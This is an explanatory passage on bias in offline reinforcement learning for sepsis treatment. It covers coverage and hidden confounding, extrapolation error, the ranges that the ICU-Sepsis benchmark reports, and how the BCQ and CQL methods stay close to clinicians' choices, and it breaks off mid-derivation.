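# Bias from clinicians' past choices in offline reinforcement learning for medicine

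## What does it mean to learn treatment from hospital records?

Offline reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning that finds a rule for making repeated decisions from a fixed set of past records, with no new trials. In medicine, the records describe patients whom clinicians have already treated, and the rule is a treatment strategy that specifies what to give a patient now and what to give next once their condition has changed. Researchers turned to this approach because hospitals have a lot of data on treatments whose best use remains uncertain, and because no hospital could let an algorithm experiment freely on critically ill people.

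The main difficulty is that clinicians had reasons for choosing the treatments in the records. They never gave some treatments to some kinds of patient, and they sometimes acted on information missing from the records, such as how ill a patient looked. Either habit can bias both the rule that an algorithm learns and the estimate of how well that rule would work.

### A patient with sepsis as a decision problem

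Sepsis, a life-threatening failure of the organs that occurs when the body's response to an infection goes wrong, has become the standard test case. According to *Artificial intelligence in health care*, an article on accountability and safety, clinicians in intensive care traditionally aim for a mean arterial blood pressure above 65 mmHg and give fluids through a vein until these bring no further improvement. If that is not enough, they start vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels. The right balance between fluids and vasopressors is still debated. More than 40% of patients in septic shock, the stage at which fluids alone cannot maintain blood pressure, die in hospital. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2019), in *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare*, point out that clinicians vary widely in how they manage sepsis, and that each choice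 affects both the patient's later health and the treatment options that remain.

Suppose a 64-year-old woman with pneumonia arrives in intensive care with falling blood pressure. Every few hours, her clinicians assess her and choose doses. In reinforcement learning, her *state* is the description of her at one decision point, including vital signs, laboratory results and age. An *action* is the treatment she gets at that point. A *reward* is a number that scores the result, here based on whether she survives. A *policy* is a rule that maps each state to an action or to a probability for each action. Her full sequence of states, actions and rewards is a *trajectory*.

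Spear, Pope and Sebire (2022), in *Evaluating covariate balance for long time horizon Markov decision processes*, observe that work on sepsis has consistently reused the same data and problem definition. The data come from MIMIC-III, an open, anonymised database of more than 60,000 intensive-care admissions in Boston between 2001 and 2012. Each trajectory runs from 24 hours before the onset of sepsis to 48 hours after it, and researchers divide it into at most 18 four-hour steps. At each step, the action combines one of five levels of intravenous fluid with one of five levels of vasopressor, so there are 25 possible actions. The lowest level of each is no dose, and the other four are quartiles of the doses that clinicians gave.

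This definition goes back to the AI Clinician, a system that Matthieu Komorowski and colleagues published in 2018. They estimated that its policy was better than the clinicians' own. They trained it on 17,083 patients. At each step, they sorted each patient into one of 750 states, as *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* describes. In a 2019 follow-up, *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues reported an average trajectory of about 14 steps and conceded that four hours is a coarse interval.

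The reward varies more between studies than it first appears. The AI Clinician used +100 for survival and −100 for death, judged at 90 days. *Exploring a Graph-based Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (2025) uses +1 and −1, also given only at the end of the trajectory. This difference in scale matters less than a difference in what counts as survival. *Distributional Off-Policy Evaluation with Deep Quantile Process Regression* (2026) keeps the 25 actions but counts a patient as dead only if death came within 48 hours of the last observation, which makes 1,881 deaths among 19,611 patients. A treatment that postpones death by a week would appear beneficial under this definition but show no benefit at 90 days.

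### The Q-function and the Bellman equation

Decisions come every four hours but the reward comes only at the end, so an algorithm needs a way to credit a dose on the first day for survival three months later. The Q-function, $Q^\pi(s,a)$, does this by giving the total future reward to expect if clinicians take action $a$ in state $s$ and follow policy $\pi$ from then on. Suppose the reward is +1 for survival, −1 for death and 0 at every earlier step. If the chance of survival is $p$, the expected reward is $p-(1-p)=2p-1$, so a Q-value of 0.6 means an 80% chance of survival.

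The Bellman equation ties the value of a decision at one step to the value of the decision at the next:

$$Q^\pi(s_t,a_t)=\mathbb{E}\left[\,r_t+\gamma\,Q^\pi(s_{t+1},a_{t+1})\,\right]$$

Here $r_t$ is the immediate reward, $s_{t+1}$ is the next state, and the policy $\pi$ picks the next action $a_{t+1}$. $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over everything that might happen next. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The AI Clinician used 0.99, so a late death counted almost as much as an early one.

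Some invented numbers show how the equation works. Suppose that a litre of fluid now will leave the woman stable with probability 0.7 and in shock with probability 0.3. A stable patient has a value of 0.9. A patient in shock has a value of 0.6 if she gets a vasopressor and 0.2 if she does not. Under a policy that treats shock with a vasopressor, and ignoring the discount, the litre of fluid has a value of 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.81. That corresponds to roughly a 90% chance of survival. Under a policy that withholds the vasopressor, the value falls to 0.69. The value of giving fluid now therefore depends on what clinicians do afterwards.

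To find the best policy, rather than the value of a particular one, the algorithm assumes the best available action at the next step:

$$Q^*(s_t,a_t)=\mathbb{E}\left[\,r_t+\gamma\,\max_{a'}Q^*(s_{t+1},a')\,\right]$$

Working backwards from the last step yields $Q^*$ at every step, and the best policy takes the action with the highest value in each state. All of this relies on the Markov property, which means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. Riachi, Mamdani and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, do not consider this a severe restriction, because designers can include a summary of the patient's history in the state.

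### Learning from a log instead of by trial

Game-playing algorithms learn their Q-values by acting, observing the result, updating the policy and acting again. If one overrates a move, it will eventually make that move, get a poor result and lower its estimate. Q-learning, the classic method, is guaranteed to reach the right values in simple problems, but only if it keeps trying every action in every state indefinitely.

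In offline learning, the learner cannot try treatments itself. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) defines the setting as one in which the dataset is collected once, training never alters it, and the policy is put into use only after training has finished. If the learner overrates a treatment during training, no new trial can correct the estimate. The *logging policy*, often called the behaviour policy, produced the data, and here it is the clinicians' combined practice. The *target policy* is the new one that researchers want to learn or score. The states and actions in the records differ from those that the target policy would produce, a difference called *distribution shift*.

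The logging policy averages over clinicians, so it may not match how any one of them treats patients. If half of the clinicians in a unit always start a vasopressor in a given state and the other half always wait, the logging policy starts it with probability 0.5, even though each clinician always makes the same choice. *Model Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) notes that historical data may come from several clinicians with different policies, and that clinicians do not choose at random. *Expert-Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Offline Policy Learning and Evaluation* (2020) models the mixture by assuming that physicians follow a consensus treatment most of the time and otherwise pick any action with equal probability. This assumption simplifies the mathematics but is optimistic, since a physician who departs from the consensus usually has a reason.

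Learning from hospital records is possible because clinicians disagree. If they all treated each kind of patient identically, there would be no alternative treatments to compare. The method in *Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning* (Matsson, Litman and Johansson, 2025) relies on this variation and assumes that the data come from multiple practitioners. Comparing outcomes among similar patients is fair if the recorded state contains everything that influenced both treatment and outcome, because the remaining differences in treatment then reflect clinicians' habits. If the state is missing something, those differences may partly reflect the patients.

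Statisticians worked on this problem long before anyone applied reinforcement learning to intensive care. James Robins's 1986 paper *A new approach to causal inference in mortality studies* examined workers with long exposure to a harmful substance. Leaving a job ends a worker's exposure, and people in poor health are more likely to leave. When a risk factor of this kind both results from past exposure and determines later exposure, standard analyses can underestimate the harm whether or not they adjust for it. Robins reanalysed data on copper smelter workers and found an effect of arsenic on deaths that the standard methods had missed. Blood pressure plays the same double role in sepsis, because it is affected by the fluids a patient has already received and is also a reason for clinicians to give a vasopressor later.

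Murphy (2003), in *Optimal dynamic treatment regimes*, built on this work to estimate the best sequence of decisions from experimental or observational data. A dynamic treatment regime is a list of decision rules, one for each time interval, and is equivalent to a policy in reinforcement learning. Murphy's method uses a version of the Bellman equation with a fixed number of steps.

### Three conditions for answering "what if"

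Learning a new policy requires estimating what would have happened to past patients under different treatment. Statisticians express this with *potential outcomes*. Here $Y$ is the patient's actual outcome, $A_t$ is the treatment that clinicians chose at step $t$, and $H_t$ is everything recorded before that choice. The potential outcome $Y(\bar a)$ is the outcome the patient would have had under the treatment sequence $\bar a=(a_1,\dots,a_T)$, whether or not she received it. The records contain only one potential outcome for each patient. *A tutorial on optimal dynamic treatment regimes* (Wang and Tom, 2025) gives the conditions under which average potential outcomes can still be estimated from records.

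*Consistency* connects the potential outcomes to the data:

$$\text{if } \bar A=\bar a, \text{ then } Y=Y(\bar a)$$

A patient who received a given sequence of treatments must show the outcome that belongs to that sequence, and the same must hold for the states along the way. This requires each action to stand for one treatment. The fluid levels in the sepsis setup add together crystalloids, colloids and blood products, and in the AI Clinician the fourth level runs from 180 to 530 mL over four hours. If these treatments have different effects, "level four" has no single outcome. Wang and Tom also assume that one patient's treatment does not affect another patient's outcome.

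*Coverage*, which statisticians call positivity or overlap, requires that clinicians sometimes did what the target policy would do. With $\mu$ for the logging policy and $\pi$ for the target policy,

$$\text{if } \pi(a\mid h)>0, \text{ then } \mu(a\mid h)>0$$

for every history $h$ that can arise under the target policy. Wang and Tom set a stricter rule, under which every available treatment must have some chance of occurring after every possible history. Murphy asks only for the treatments that the regime itself calls for, and restricts the search to regimes that pass this test. With a finite number of patients, a probability just above zero is of little help, so in practice clinicians must have taken the action often enough in similar states. Komorowski and colleagues accordingly let the AI Clinician choose only among actions that clinicians took fairly frequently. Even so, its recommended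 action was one that clinicians had taken more than 5% of the time in 513 of the 750 states, which leaves 237 states where the recommendation was rarer than that.

*Sequential exchangeability* concerns the reasons for treatment:

$$Y(\bar a)\perp A_t\mid H_t \quad\text{for every step } t \text{ and every sequence } \bar a$$

The symbol $\perp$ means "is statistically independent of", and the potential states along the way must satisfy the same condition. Among patients with the same recorded history, those who received the vasopressor and those who did not must have had the same prospects, on average, under any given course of treatment. A trial that randomises treatment at every step guarantees this. In ordinary records it is an assumption, known as "no unmeasured confounding". Murphy points out that an unmeasured cause does not violate the condition if it affects treatment only through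 recorded information. For example, nobody measures the severity of the woman's infection directly, but this is harmless as long as her clinicians respond only to the blood pressure and laboratory values in her chart. If they also respond to the colour of her skin, and nobody records it, the condition may fail.

The three conditions fit together in one line. For the last decision, with $Y(a)$ for the outcome if the patient receives $a$ at that point,

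$$\mathbb{E}[Y(a)\mid H=h]=\mathbb{E}[Y(a)\mid H=h,A=a]=\mathbb{E}[Y\mid H=h,A=a]$$

The left-hand side is the quantity of interest, the average outcome if every patient with history $h$ received $a$. The first equality follows from exchangeability, which makes the patients who received $a$ representative of the others with the same history. The second follows from consistency. Coverage ensures that some patients with history $h$ did receive $a$, so the average on the right-hand side is defined. Researchers can compute that average from records, and it is the Q-value of the last step. Repeating the argument backwards gives the Q-values of the earlier steps. *Q- and A-Learning Methods for Estimating Optimal Dynamic Treatment Regimes* (Schulte et al., 2012) proves the result for any number of steps.

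The Markov property is not one of the three conditions and cannot replace any of them. It concerns how well the present state predicts the next one, whereas exchangeability concerns why clinicians chose the treatments they did. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) accepts the Markov property as grounds for compressing a long history into a state, but not as a substitute for exchangeability. Zhao (2026) gives researchers in medicine the same warning in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*.

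### Missing coverage and hidden confounding

Failures of coverage and exchangeability both lead to wrong Q-values, but they have different causes, and fixing one may not help with the other.

Missing coverage is a lack of examples in the records. Riachi and colleagues discuss an early sepsis policy that recommended less aggressive treatment for the most severely ill patients. Clinicians had treated such patients aggressively, so an algorithm had no cases from which to learn that holding back might be worse. A larger dataset from the same clinicians would not have helped. If clinicians give a treatment to one patient in a thousand, going from 10,000 records to 100,000 increases the number of examples from about ten to about a hundred, but if they never give it, there are still none. The missing information has to come from clinicians with different habits, from a trial, or from an assumption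 about how the treatment would work.

Hidden confounding can occur even when there is plenty of data. A *hidden confounder* influenced both the clinicians' choice and the outcome but is missing from the data. The most familiar form in medicine is *confounding by indication*, where sicker patients get more treatment, so the treatment looks harmful. Gottesman and colleagues give the example of severely ill sepsis patients, who receive fluids earlier than healthier patients but still do worse because they were sicker to begin with. Murphy, Van Der Lann and Robins (2001), in *Marginal mean models for dynamic regimes*, distinguish planned selection, where explicit rules assign more treatment to more severe cases, from unplanned selection, which comes from staff judgment. An analyst who knows the rules can adjust for the planned part, but the unplanned part may depend on impressions that no database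 contains.

A made-up case shows how large the distortion can be. A group of patients have identical recorded states, but half of them look gravely ill at the bedside. A vasopressor raises everyone's chance of survival by ten percentage points, from 50% to 60% in the grave patients and from 80% to 90% in the others. Clinicians give it to 80% of the grave patients and 20% of the others, so 66% of treated patients survive, compared with 74% of untreated patients. Anyone who has only the records will conclude that the drug lowers survival by eight points, when it actually raises it by ten. Adding more patients would make the estimate more precise but would not remove this bias.

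Coverage in this example is excellent, since clinicians often gave the drug and often withheld it. A randomised trial of two vasopressor doses is the reverse case. Chance assigns the dose, so no hidden reason can affect the choice, but the trial contains no examples of a third dose. This is why Zhao cautions that algorithms that stay close to the data cannot repair a causal effect that the data do not identify. *Sharp Causal Bounds for Dynamic Treatment Regimes* (2026) makes a similar point about statistical methods: the usual justification for Q-learning, for reweighting patients and for Robins's own formula no longer holds when an unmeasured factor affects both treatment and later outcomes.

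Both problems also affect *off-policy evaluation*, which estimates how well a target policy would do from data that the logging policy produced. In the example above, an evaluation would estimate 74% survival under a policy of withholding the vasopressor, although only 65% of patients would survive. Because the algorithm learned from the same records, the evaluation would appear to confirm its mistaken result.

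Researchers can look for missing coverage by counting how often clinicians took each action in each state. They cannot do the same for an unrecorded reason, and Spear and colleagues describe exchangeability as unverifiable. Researchers can add more of what clinicians knew to the state, but this leaves fewer decisions for each combination of state and action. The AI Clinician's 17,083 patients, at about 14 steps each, provide roughly 240,000 decisions for 18,750 combinations, or about 13 per combination if they were spread evenly. Splitting every state by five more yes-or-no observations would produce 600,000 combinations, most of them with no patients.

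## What can the data say about treatments clinicians rarely gave?

A few common treatments account for most of the decisions in the AI Clinician's records. If clinicians had spread their choices evenly, the records would hold about 13 decisions for each combination of state and action. *Which Comparisons Can a Clinical Offline RL Benchmark Support?* (Alif, Mustari and Afrin, 2026) examined ICU-Sepsis, a simulation of sepsis care that other researchers built from the same database. Of its 17,825 combinations of state and action, only 2,238 occurred more than 20 times in the records. That is an average of about three of the 25 treatments per state, yet a learning algorithm that compares all 25 needs a value for each.

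### States where every patient got the same treatment

If clinicians always made the same choice in a state, their records can't show whether another choice would have been better. Suppose 400 patients passed through a state, clinicians gave all of them a vasopressor, and 70% survived. If the reward is 1 for survival and 0 for death, the value of a treatment is the chance of survival, so the value of the vasopressor is about 0.70. The value of withholding it can't be estimated the same way, because no patient went without it. The records would be identical whether 90% or 20% of patients would have survived without the drug, so no method can use them to tell which is true.

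Gaps of this kind can be structural or random. *Add-On Regimes and Their Relevance for Quantifying the Effects of Opioid-Sparing Treatments* (2025) gives the example of NSAIDs, anti-inflammatory painkillers that doctors avoid in patients with heart failure. The gap is structural if no patient with heart failure ever gets one, and random if doctors could have prescribed the drug to some group but happened not to. More records can fill only random gaps. For structural gaps, *Studying continuous, time-varying, and/or complex exposures using longitudinal modified treatment policies* (2023) suggests changing the question, for instance by studying a rule that alters treatment only for patients who could have received the alternative. The data can then support an answer, though it covers fewer patients.

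### How a noisy estimate becomes a recommendation

Most current algorithms fit a function, often a neural network, that returns a value for every action, even those clinicians never took. A table of averages would leave those entries blank. *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2018) uses the term *extrapolation error* for an unrealistic value given to a combination of state and action that is missing from the data, and it identifies three causes. The data may contain nothing similar to the combination, a finite sample gives inexact transition probabilities, and training puts most weight on combinations that are common in the data, which may not be the ones the new policy would choose.

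Extrapolation errors can be too low as well as too high, so one might expect them to cancel out. They do not, because the Bellman equation for the best policy takes the maximum over the next actions. Imagine a state with 20 possible actions, each of which truly gives a 0.70 chance of survival. The estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.10. Each estimate is right on average, but the largest of the 20 is not:

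$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{i\le 20}\,(0.70+0.10\,Z_i)\Big]=0.70+0.10\times 1.87\approx 0.89$$

Here the $Z_i$ are standard normal variables, and 1.87 is the average value of the largest of 20 of them. The algorithm predicts that 89% of patients will survive, although no choice of treatment would save more than 70%. An error of 0.10 is not unusual, since it is the standard error of a 70% survival rate measured in 21 patients.

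In practice, errors are usually larger for rare actions. Suppose that five of the 20 actions are common and have errors with a standard deviation of 0.02, while the other 15 are rare and have errors with a standard deviation of 0.10. The highest estimate then averages about 0.87 and belongs to a rare action more than 99% of the time, even though all 20 actions are equally good. *Continuous Doubly Constrained Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes the same pattern, in which errors can average zero everywhere and still vary far more where data are scarce, so the highest estimate tends to belong to an action with little data.

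The inflated value then spreads to earlier decisions. Unlike ordinary supervised learning, which trains on recorded facts, Q-learning uses targets that depend on its own current estimates, as *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction* (2019) explains. An action that leads to the state above therefore gets a value near 0.89 instead of 0.70, even if clinicians took that action thousands of times. If all 20 actions at the earlier step lead to such states, and their estimates carry new errors of the same size, the maximum at that step averages about 1.07, which a neural network can output even though no survival probability can exceed 1.

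Fujimoto and colleagues wrote this process as an equation. Let $\varepsilon(s,a)$ be the true value of an action under a policy $\pi$ minus the value computed from the data, $p$ the true transition probabilities, $\hat p$ those in the data, and $\hat V(s')$ the value that the data give to the next state. Then

$$\varepsilon(s,a)=\sum_{s'}\big(p(s'\mid s,a)-\hat p(s'\mid s,a)\big)\big(r+\gamma \hat V(s')\big)+\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\sum_{a'}\pi(a'\mid s')\,\varepsilon(s',a')$$

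The first sum is the new error at this step, which comes from wrong transition probabilities. The second is the error from all later steps, weighted by how likely the patient is to reach them. The estimated value of a well-documented decision early in a stay can be badly wrong because of a treatment that clinicians almost never gave two days later.

Neural networks can make the problem worse because raising the value of one action during training tends to raise the values of similar actions too. *Regularized Behavior Value Estimation* (2021) describes a loop in which an inflated target raises the value of a recorded action, which raises the value of a similar unrecorded action, which then produces an even higher target. Offline training collects no new patient outcomes that could interrupt this loop.

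Fujimoto and colleagues tested how much this matters on a simulated one-legged robot. They trained two copies of the same algorithm simultaneously on the same data, but only one copy chose the robot's actions. The other copy did worse in every trial. When they trained the algorithm on a million steps of data from an expert controller, it soon began to choose actions the expert would not have taken, and its value estimates grew without limit. The robot's actions are continuous rather than a choice among 25 dose combinations, so the size of the effect may not carry over to medicine.

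But the same thing seems to happen with patients, and it may be why an early sepsis policy withheld treatment from the most severely ill. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, found the same tendency in policies they trained on 19,275 sepsis patients. Many of the sickest patients die despite aggressive care, so the common treatments had low estimated values based on plenty of data. The rarer alternatives had noisy estimates, as *How Consistent are Clinicians?* (2024) notes, and some came out higher.

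Noise may not be the only reason policies lean towards inaction. *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis* (2021) found that they also do so when a single state mixes patients who differ in important ways. It labels each action in a state as accepted, rejected or unobserved instead of recommending just one, which at least shows clinicians where evidence is missing.

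The predicted results can be as implausible as the recommendations. Gottesman and colleagues scored survival as +100 and death as −100, and discounted rewards by 5% per step. With stays of average length, a policy with no deaths would be worth about 50. The estimate from a model fitted to the records was about 70, which would require no deaths and much shorter stays.

In *Support-Constrained Offline Policy Improvement for Pediatric ECMO from Limited Clinical Data*, Golivand Darvishvand, Prabhakar and colleagues (2026) used data from 78 children on ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. They first used fitted Q-iteration, which applies the Bellman update repeatedly to a fixed dataset. The resulting policy had a high estimated value but departed substantially from what clinicians did. They then grouped similar patient states and let the algorithm improve only on actions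 that clinicians had taken at least 5, 10 or 15 times in a group. This cut disagreement with the clinicians by 71%. The first policy's high estimated value is weak evidence in its favour, because overestimating the value of rare actions would also produce a high estimate and frequent disagreement.

### Small departures add up over a hospital stay

A new policy also changes the states that patients reach later. If it gives less fluid on the first day, patients on the second day will be in different states from those in the records. Levine and colleagues list this as one source of distribution shift, along with maximising expected return.

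The shift builds up with each decision. Suppose a policy has a 5% chance at each step of choosing a treatment that takes the patient into a state rarely seen in the data. Over the AI Clinician's average of 14 steps, the chance that this happens at least once is $1-0.95^{14}$, or 51%. If the estimates are unreliable from that point on, a stay of $T$ steps with a small departure probability $\delta$ has roughly $\delta T^2/2$ unreliable steps on average, so a stay twice as long has about four times as many.

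Alif and colleagues measured something similar in ICU-Sepsis. Actions with 20 or fewer examples make up 12.1% of the clinicians' decisions, but 47.6% of simulated stays include at least one. Under one learned policy, these actions make up 3.4% of decisions and appear in 13.3% of stays.

Length causes a further problem, which is that the number of possible treatment sequences explodes. With two treatments and 14 steps there are already 16,384 sequences, almost as many as the AI Clinician had patients. With 25 treatments there are about $3.7\times10^{19}$. Xiao, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *The Curse of Passive Data Collection in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, proved that this can defeat any algorithm. To find a policy within $\epsilon$ of the best, the number of recorded episodes must in the worst case grow at least in proportion to

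$$\frac{A^{\min(S-1,\,H)}}{\epsilon^2}$$

where $A$ is the number of actions, $S$ the number of states and $H$ the number of steps. This holds even if someone picks the best possible logging policy before data collection starts. The difficulty is that a good outcome may depend on one exact sequence, which a policy fixed in advance will rarely follow. An experimenter who can adapt to earlier results needs far fewer episodes, because the number grows only polynomially.

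The theorem describes the worst case. Real patients are probably easier to learn from, since similar doses tend to have similar effects. Xiao and colleagues stress that the problem is tractable when either the number of states or the number of steps is small. But they are sceptical of the field's encouraging results, and found that almost all of them use data from a noisy version of a policy that was already close to optimal.

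### A benchmark with most of its outcomes missing

To compare algorithms, researchers need to know how good each learned policy really is. Choudhary, Gupta and Thomas (2024) built the simulation in *ICU-Sepsis* for this purpose. They sorted about 17,000 patients from MIMIC-III into states, much as the AI Clinician did, and counted how often each action led from one state to another. If clinicians took an action 40 times in a state and the patient moved to a particular next state 10 of those times, the probability of that transition is 0.25. From these probabilities, a computer can calculate exactly what share of simulated patients would survive under any policy. Choudhary and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions about real treatment from the results.

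Choudhary and colleagues estimated transitions only for actions with more than 20 examples in a state, and compared the results with those from the AI Clinician's threshold of 5. With the threshold at 20, the best possible policy had a survival rate of 88%, compared with 77% in the records. With the threshold at 5, the best policy reached 96%, and its average stay lasted 24.8 steps instead of the 13.3 in the records. They suspected that this policy relied on rare actions that had worked out well by luck. To test this, they removed actions at random, and the results varied more with the lower threshold, as they would if the policy's success depended on a few lucky entries.

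The higher threshold leaves 15,587 combinations without an estimate. For these, ICU-Sepsis uses the *mean rule*, which treats an unsupported action as the average of the supported actions in the same state. The software also offers a *terminate rule*, which makes any unsupported action fatal to the patient. Choudhary and colleagues reject the terminate rule as artificial. They regard unsupported actions as unavailable, and they do not want algorithms to show large improvements just by learning to avoid invented deaths.

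The choice between the rules can decide the result. Alif and colleagues calculated that a policy that picks among the 25 actions at random has a survival rate of 0.780 under the mean rule and 0.008 under the terminate rule. About 86% of its choices are unsupported, so under the terminate rule almost every patient soon dies. Under the mean rule, those choices amount to random picks from treatments that clinicians used often, so the policy does about as well as the clinicians, whose survival rate is 0.782. Neither figure estimates how many real patients would survive if they got random doses.

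Both rules also hide how much an algorithm might lose by ignoring rare treatments. Under either rule, some policy that uses only supported actions is at least as good as every other policy, so the apparent loss is always zero. Alif and colleagues simulated a physician who rarely gave antibiotics, and scored outcomes from −1 for death to +1 for discharge. The best possible policy scored 0.44, but the best policy limited to the physician's common treatments scored −0.07.

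### Bounds instead of a single number

Alif and colleagues propose that benchmarks report a range for each policy. Let $J(\pi)$ be the survival rate of policy $\pi$ if the true outcomes of unsupported actions were known, and $J_{\text{term}}(\pi)$ its survival rate under the terminate rule. Let $p_\pi$ be the probability that a patient receives at least one unsupported action. Then

$$J_{\text{term}}(\pi)\;\le\;J(\pi)\;\le\;J_{\text{term}}(\pi)+p_\pi$$

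A policy's outcomes can be calculated from known transitions until its first unsupported action. The lower bound is the survival rate if every patient dies after that action, and the upper bound is the rate if every patient survives. These bounds hold whatever the effects of the rare treatments, but they are far apart for any policy that uses those treatments often.

A narrower range requires the *no-hidden-benefit* assumption, which is that taking an unsupported action once and then following the policy is, on average, no better than taking the supported actions that the mean rule averages over. The survival rate under the mean rule then becomes the upper bound. The assumption is plausible if clinicians avoid certain treatments because they know they are harmful. It is harder to accept when researchers hope to find good treatments that clinicians have overlooked, and nobody can check it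 from the benchmark's data.

| Policy | Stays with an unsupported action | Lower bound | Upper bound, no hidden benefit | Upper bound, no assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best policy using supported actions only | 0% | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0.875 |
| A policy learned with BCQ | 13.3% | 0.705 | 0.802 | 0.838 |
| Clinicians | 47.6% | 0.416 | 0.782 | 0.892 |
| Random choice | 98.9% | 0.008 | 0.780 | 0.997 |

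BCQ is designed to stay close to recorded actions, but this version has no final filter to exclude unsupported ones. Alif and colleagues call a comparison certified when the lower bound of one policy is above the upper bound of the other. With the no-hidden-benefit assumption, the best supported policy is certified as better than the clinicians, because its lower bound is 0.875 and their upper bound is 0.782. Without the assumption, the clinicians' upper bound is 0.892, so the comparison is unresolved. The clinicians' range is wide, even though the original records show that 77% of patients survived under their care, because the benchmark discards what happened after their rarer choices.

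To test how often comparisons hold without the assumption, they applied 20 learning methods to each of 50 simulated datasets, which gave 50 policies per dataset. They certified 53.5% of all pairs, but most of these involved two policies that never take an unsupported action and so have no range. Among pairs where at least one policy takes such actions, they certified only 6.6%. The ranges are too wide compared with the differences between policies. For the BCQ policy, the range without the assumption covers 13 percentage points, while the gap between the clinicians and the best supported policy under the mean rule is 9 points.

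Assuming that there is no hidden benefit raises the share from 6.6% to 46.3%, but half of the claims that need this assumption fail once the hidden benefit reaches 9% of its theoretical maximum. For the BCQ policy, 10% of the maximum is a survival gain of only 0.4 percentage points. A ranking that changes with such a small adjustment mostly reflects how the benchmark's designers filled the gaps in the data.

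### Checking the bounds on simulated patients

ICU-Sepsis has no true answers to compare with, so Alif and colleagues used an older sepsis simulator whose transition probabilities are known exactly. It has 606 patient states and eight combinations of antibiotics, ventilation and vasopressors. They generated hospital records from it, marked the rare actions as unsupported, and compared each certified claim with the truth. When they used the true probabilities for the supported actions, all 152,237 certified claims were correct.

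That is less impressive than it sounds, since 110,330 of the claims needed no assumption and could not have been wrong. The other 41,907, which did need it, were also all correct, but in most of these experiments the simulated physician usually chose the best action, so the rare actions tended to be harmful, as the assumption requires. When the researchers made rare actions beneficial in a separate set of artificial decision problems, 2,342 of the 3,459 claims that needed the assumption were wrong.

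Real benchmarks do not have true probabilities even for common treatments. When Alif and colleagues estimated these from 2,000 or 10,000 simulated hospital stays, 10.6% of certified claims on the sepsis simulator were wrong. Most of the errors came from comparing policies that used only supported actions, so the way the benchmark filled its gaps did not cause them. In one experiment with 2,000 stays and a threshold of 5, five methods scored 0.444 to 0.453, above a rival's 0.440. Their true scores were 0.364 to 0.422, below the rival's 0.431, and all 89 of their certified wins were false. The researchers attribute this to methods that plan with an estimated model and repeat its overestimates. The same problem occurred with the 20 actions, but here it affects treatments with enough examples to count as supported.

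Allowing for sampling error by repeating the calculation on resampled hospital stays reduced the share of wrong claims from 11.0% to 2.4% across seven experiments, but it also reduced the share of pairs certified from 80.2% to 49.6%. Confidence limits with a proper 95% guarantee were so wide that no pair could be certified.

The ranges also don't prevent errors caused by information missing from the states. In one version of the simulator, the physician could see whether a patient had diabetes, but the benchmark's states did not include this. The share of wrong claims rose from 7.5% to 43.7%, even though almost all the best treatments were among the supported ones.

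## How do algorithms stay close to what clinicians did?

An algorithm cannot test a rare treatment on new patients, so most offline methods limit how much a few lucky outcomes can affect the policy. To see how these methods differ, suppose 200 patients reached the same recorded state at their last decision, and clinicians chose among four vasopressor options.

| | Low dose | Medium dose | High dose | No drug |
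|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 120 | 60 | 15 | 5 |
| Share of clinicians' choices | 60% | 30% | 7.5% | 2.5% |
| Survival | 70% | 75% | 80% | 100% |

Ordinary Q-learning picks the action with the highest estimated value, so it recommends withholding the drug because all five patients who went without it survived. If the true survival rate without the drug were 60%, five survivors in a row would still occur about 8% of the time, and a database with hundreds of states has many chances to contain such a run. Q-learning would also pass the value of 1.00 back to every earlier decision that leads to this state.

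### Excluding rare treatments

Batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ) removes rare actions from the list of options. Its first version handled continuous actions, such as a robot's movements. Fujimoto, Conti and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, adapted it to a fixed list of actions, which is the form that suits the 25 sepsis treatments. A separate model learns to predict clinicians' choices and gives an estimate $\hat\mu(a\mid s)$ of the logging policy. BCQ keeps an action only if its probability, relative to that of the most common action in the same state, is above a threshold $c$:

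$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow r+\gamma\max_{a'\,:\,\hat\mu(a'\mid s')/\max_b\hat\mu(b\mid s')\,>\,c}Q(s',a')$$

The same filter applies when the policy makes a recommendation. A threshold of 0 gives ordinary Q-learning, and a threshold close to 1 leaves only the most common action.

In the example, the relative probabilities are 1 for the low dose, 0.5 for the medium dose, 0.125 for the high dose and about 0.04 for no drug. With a threshold of 0.3, BCQ chooses between the low and medium doses and picks the medium dose. Lowering the threshold to 0.1 also allows the high dose, which 15 patients received, and BCQ picks that instead. Both thresholds are realistic, since *Data-Efficient Pipeline for Offline Reinforcement Learning with Limited Data* (2022) used 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 in its experiments on simulated sepsis patients.

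BCQ chooses among the allowed actions by estimated value alone. It treats an action just above the threshold the same as one that clinicians chose eight times as often.

### Lowering the values of rare treatments

Conservative Q-learning (CQL) keeps every action available but changes the values. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, added a penalty to the usual training objective. If $y$ is the ordinary Bellman target and $\nu$ is a comparison distribution over actions, CQL minimises

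$$\alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\nu}[Q(s,a)]-\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\mu}[Q(s,a)]\Big)+\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\mu}\big[(Q(s,a)-y)^2\big]$$

averaged over the recorded states. The penalty pushes down the values of actions that are common under $\nu$ and pushes up those that clinicians chose often, and $\alpha$ sets its strength. If the values are entries in a table, setting the derivative to zero gives

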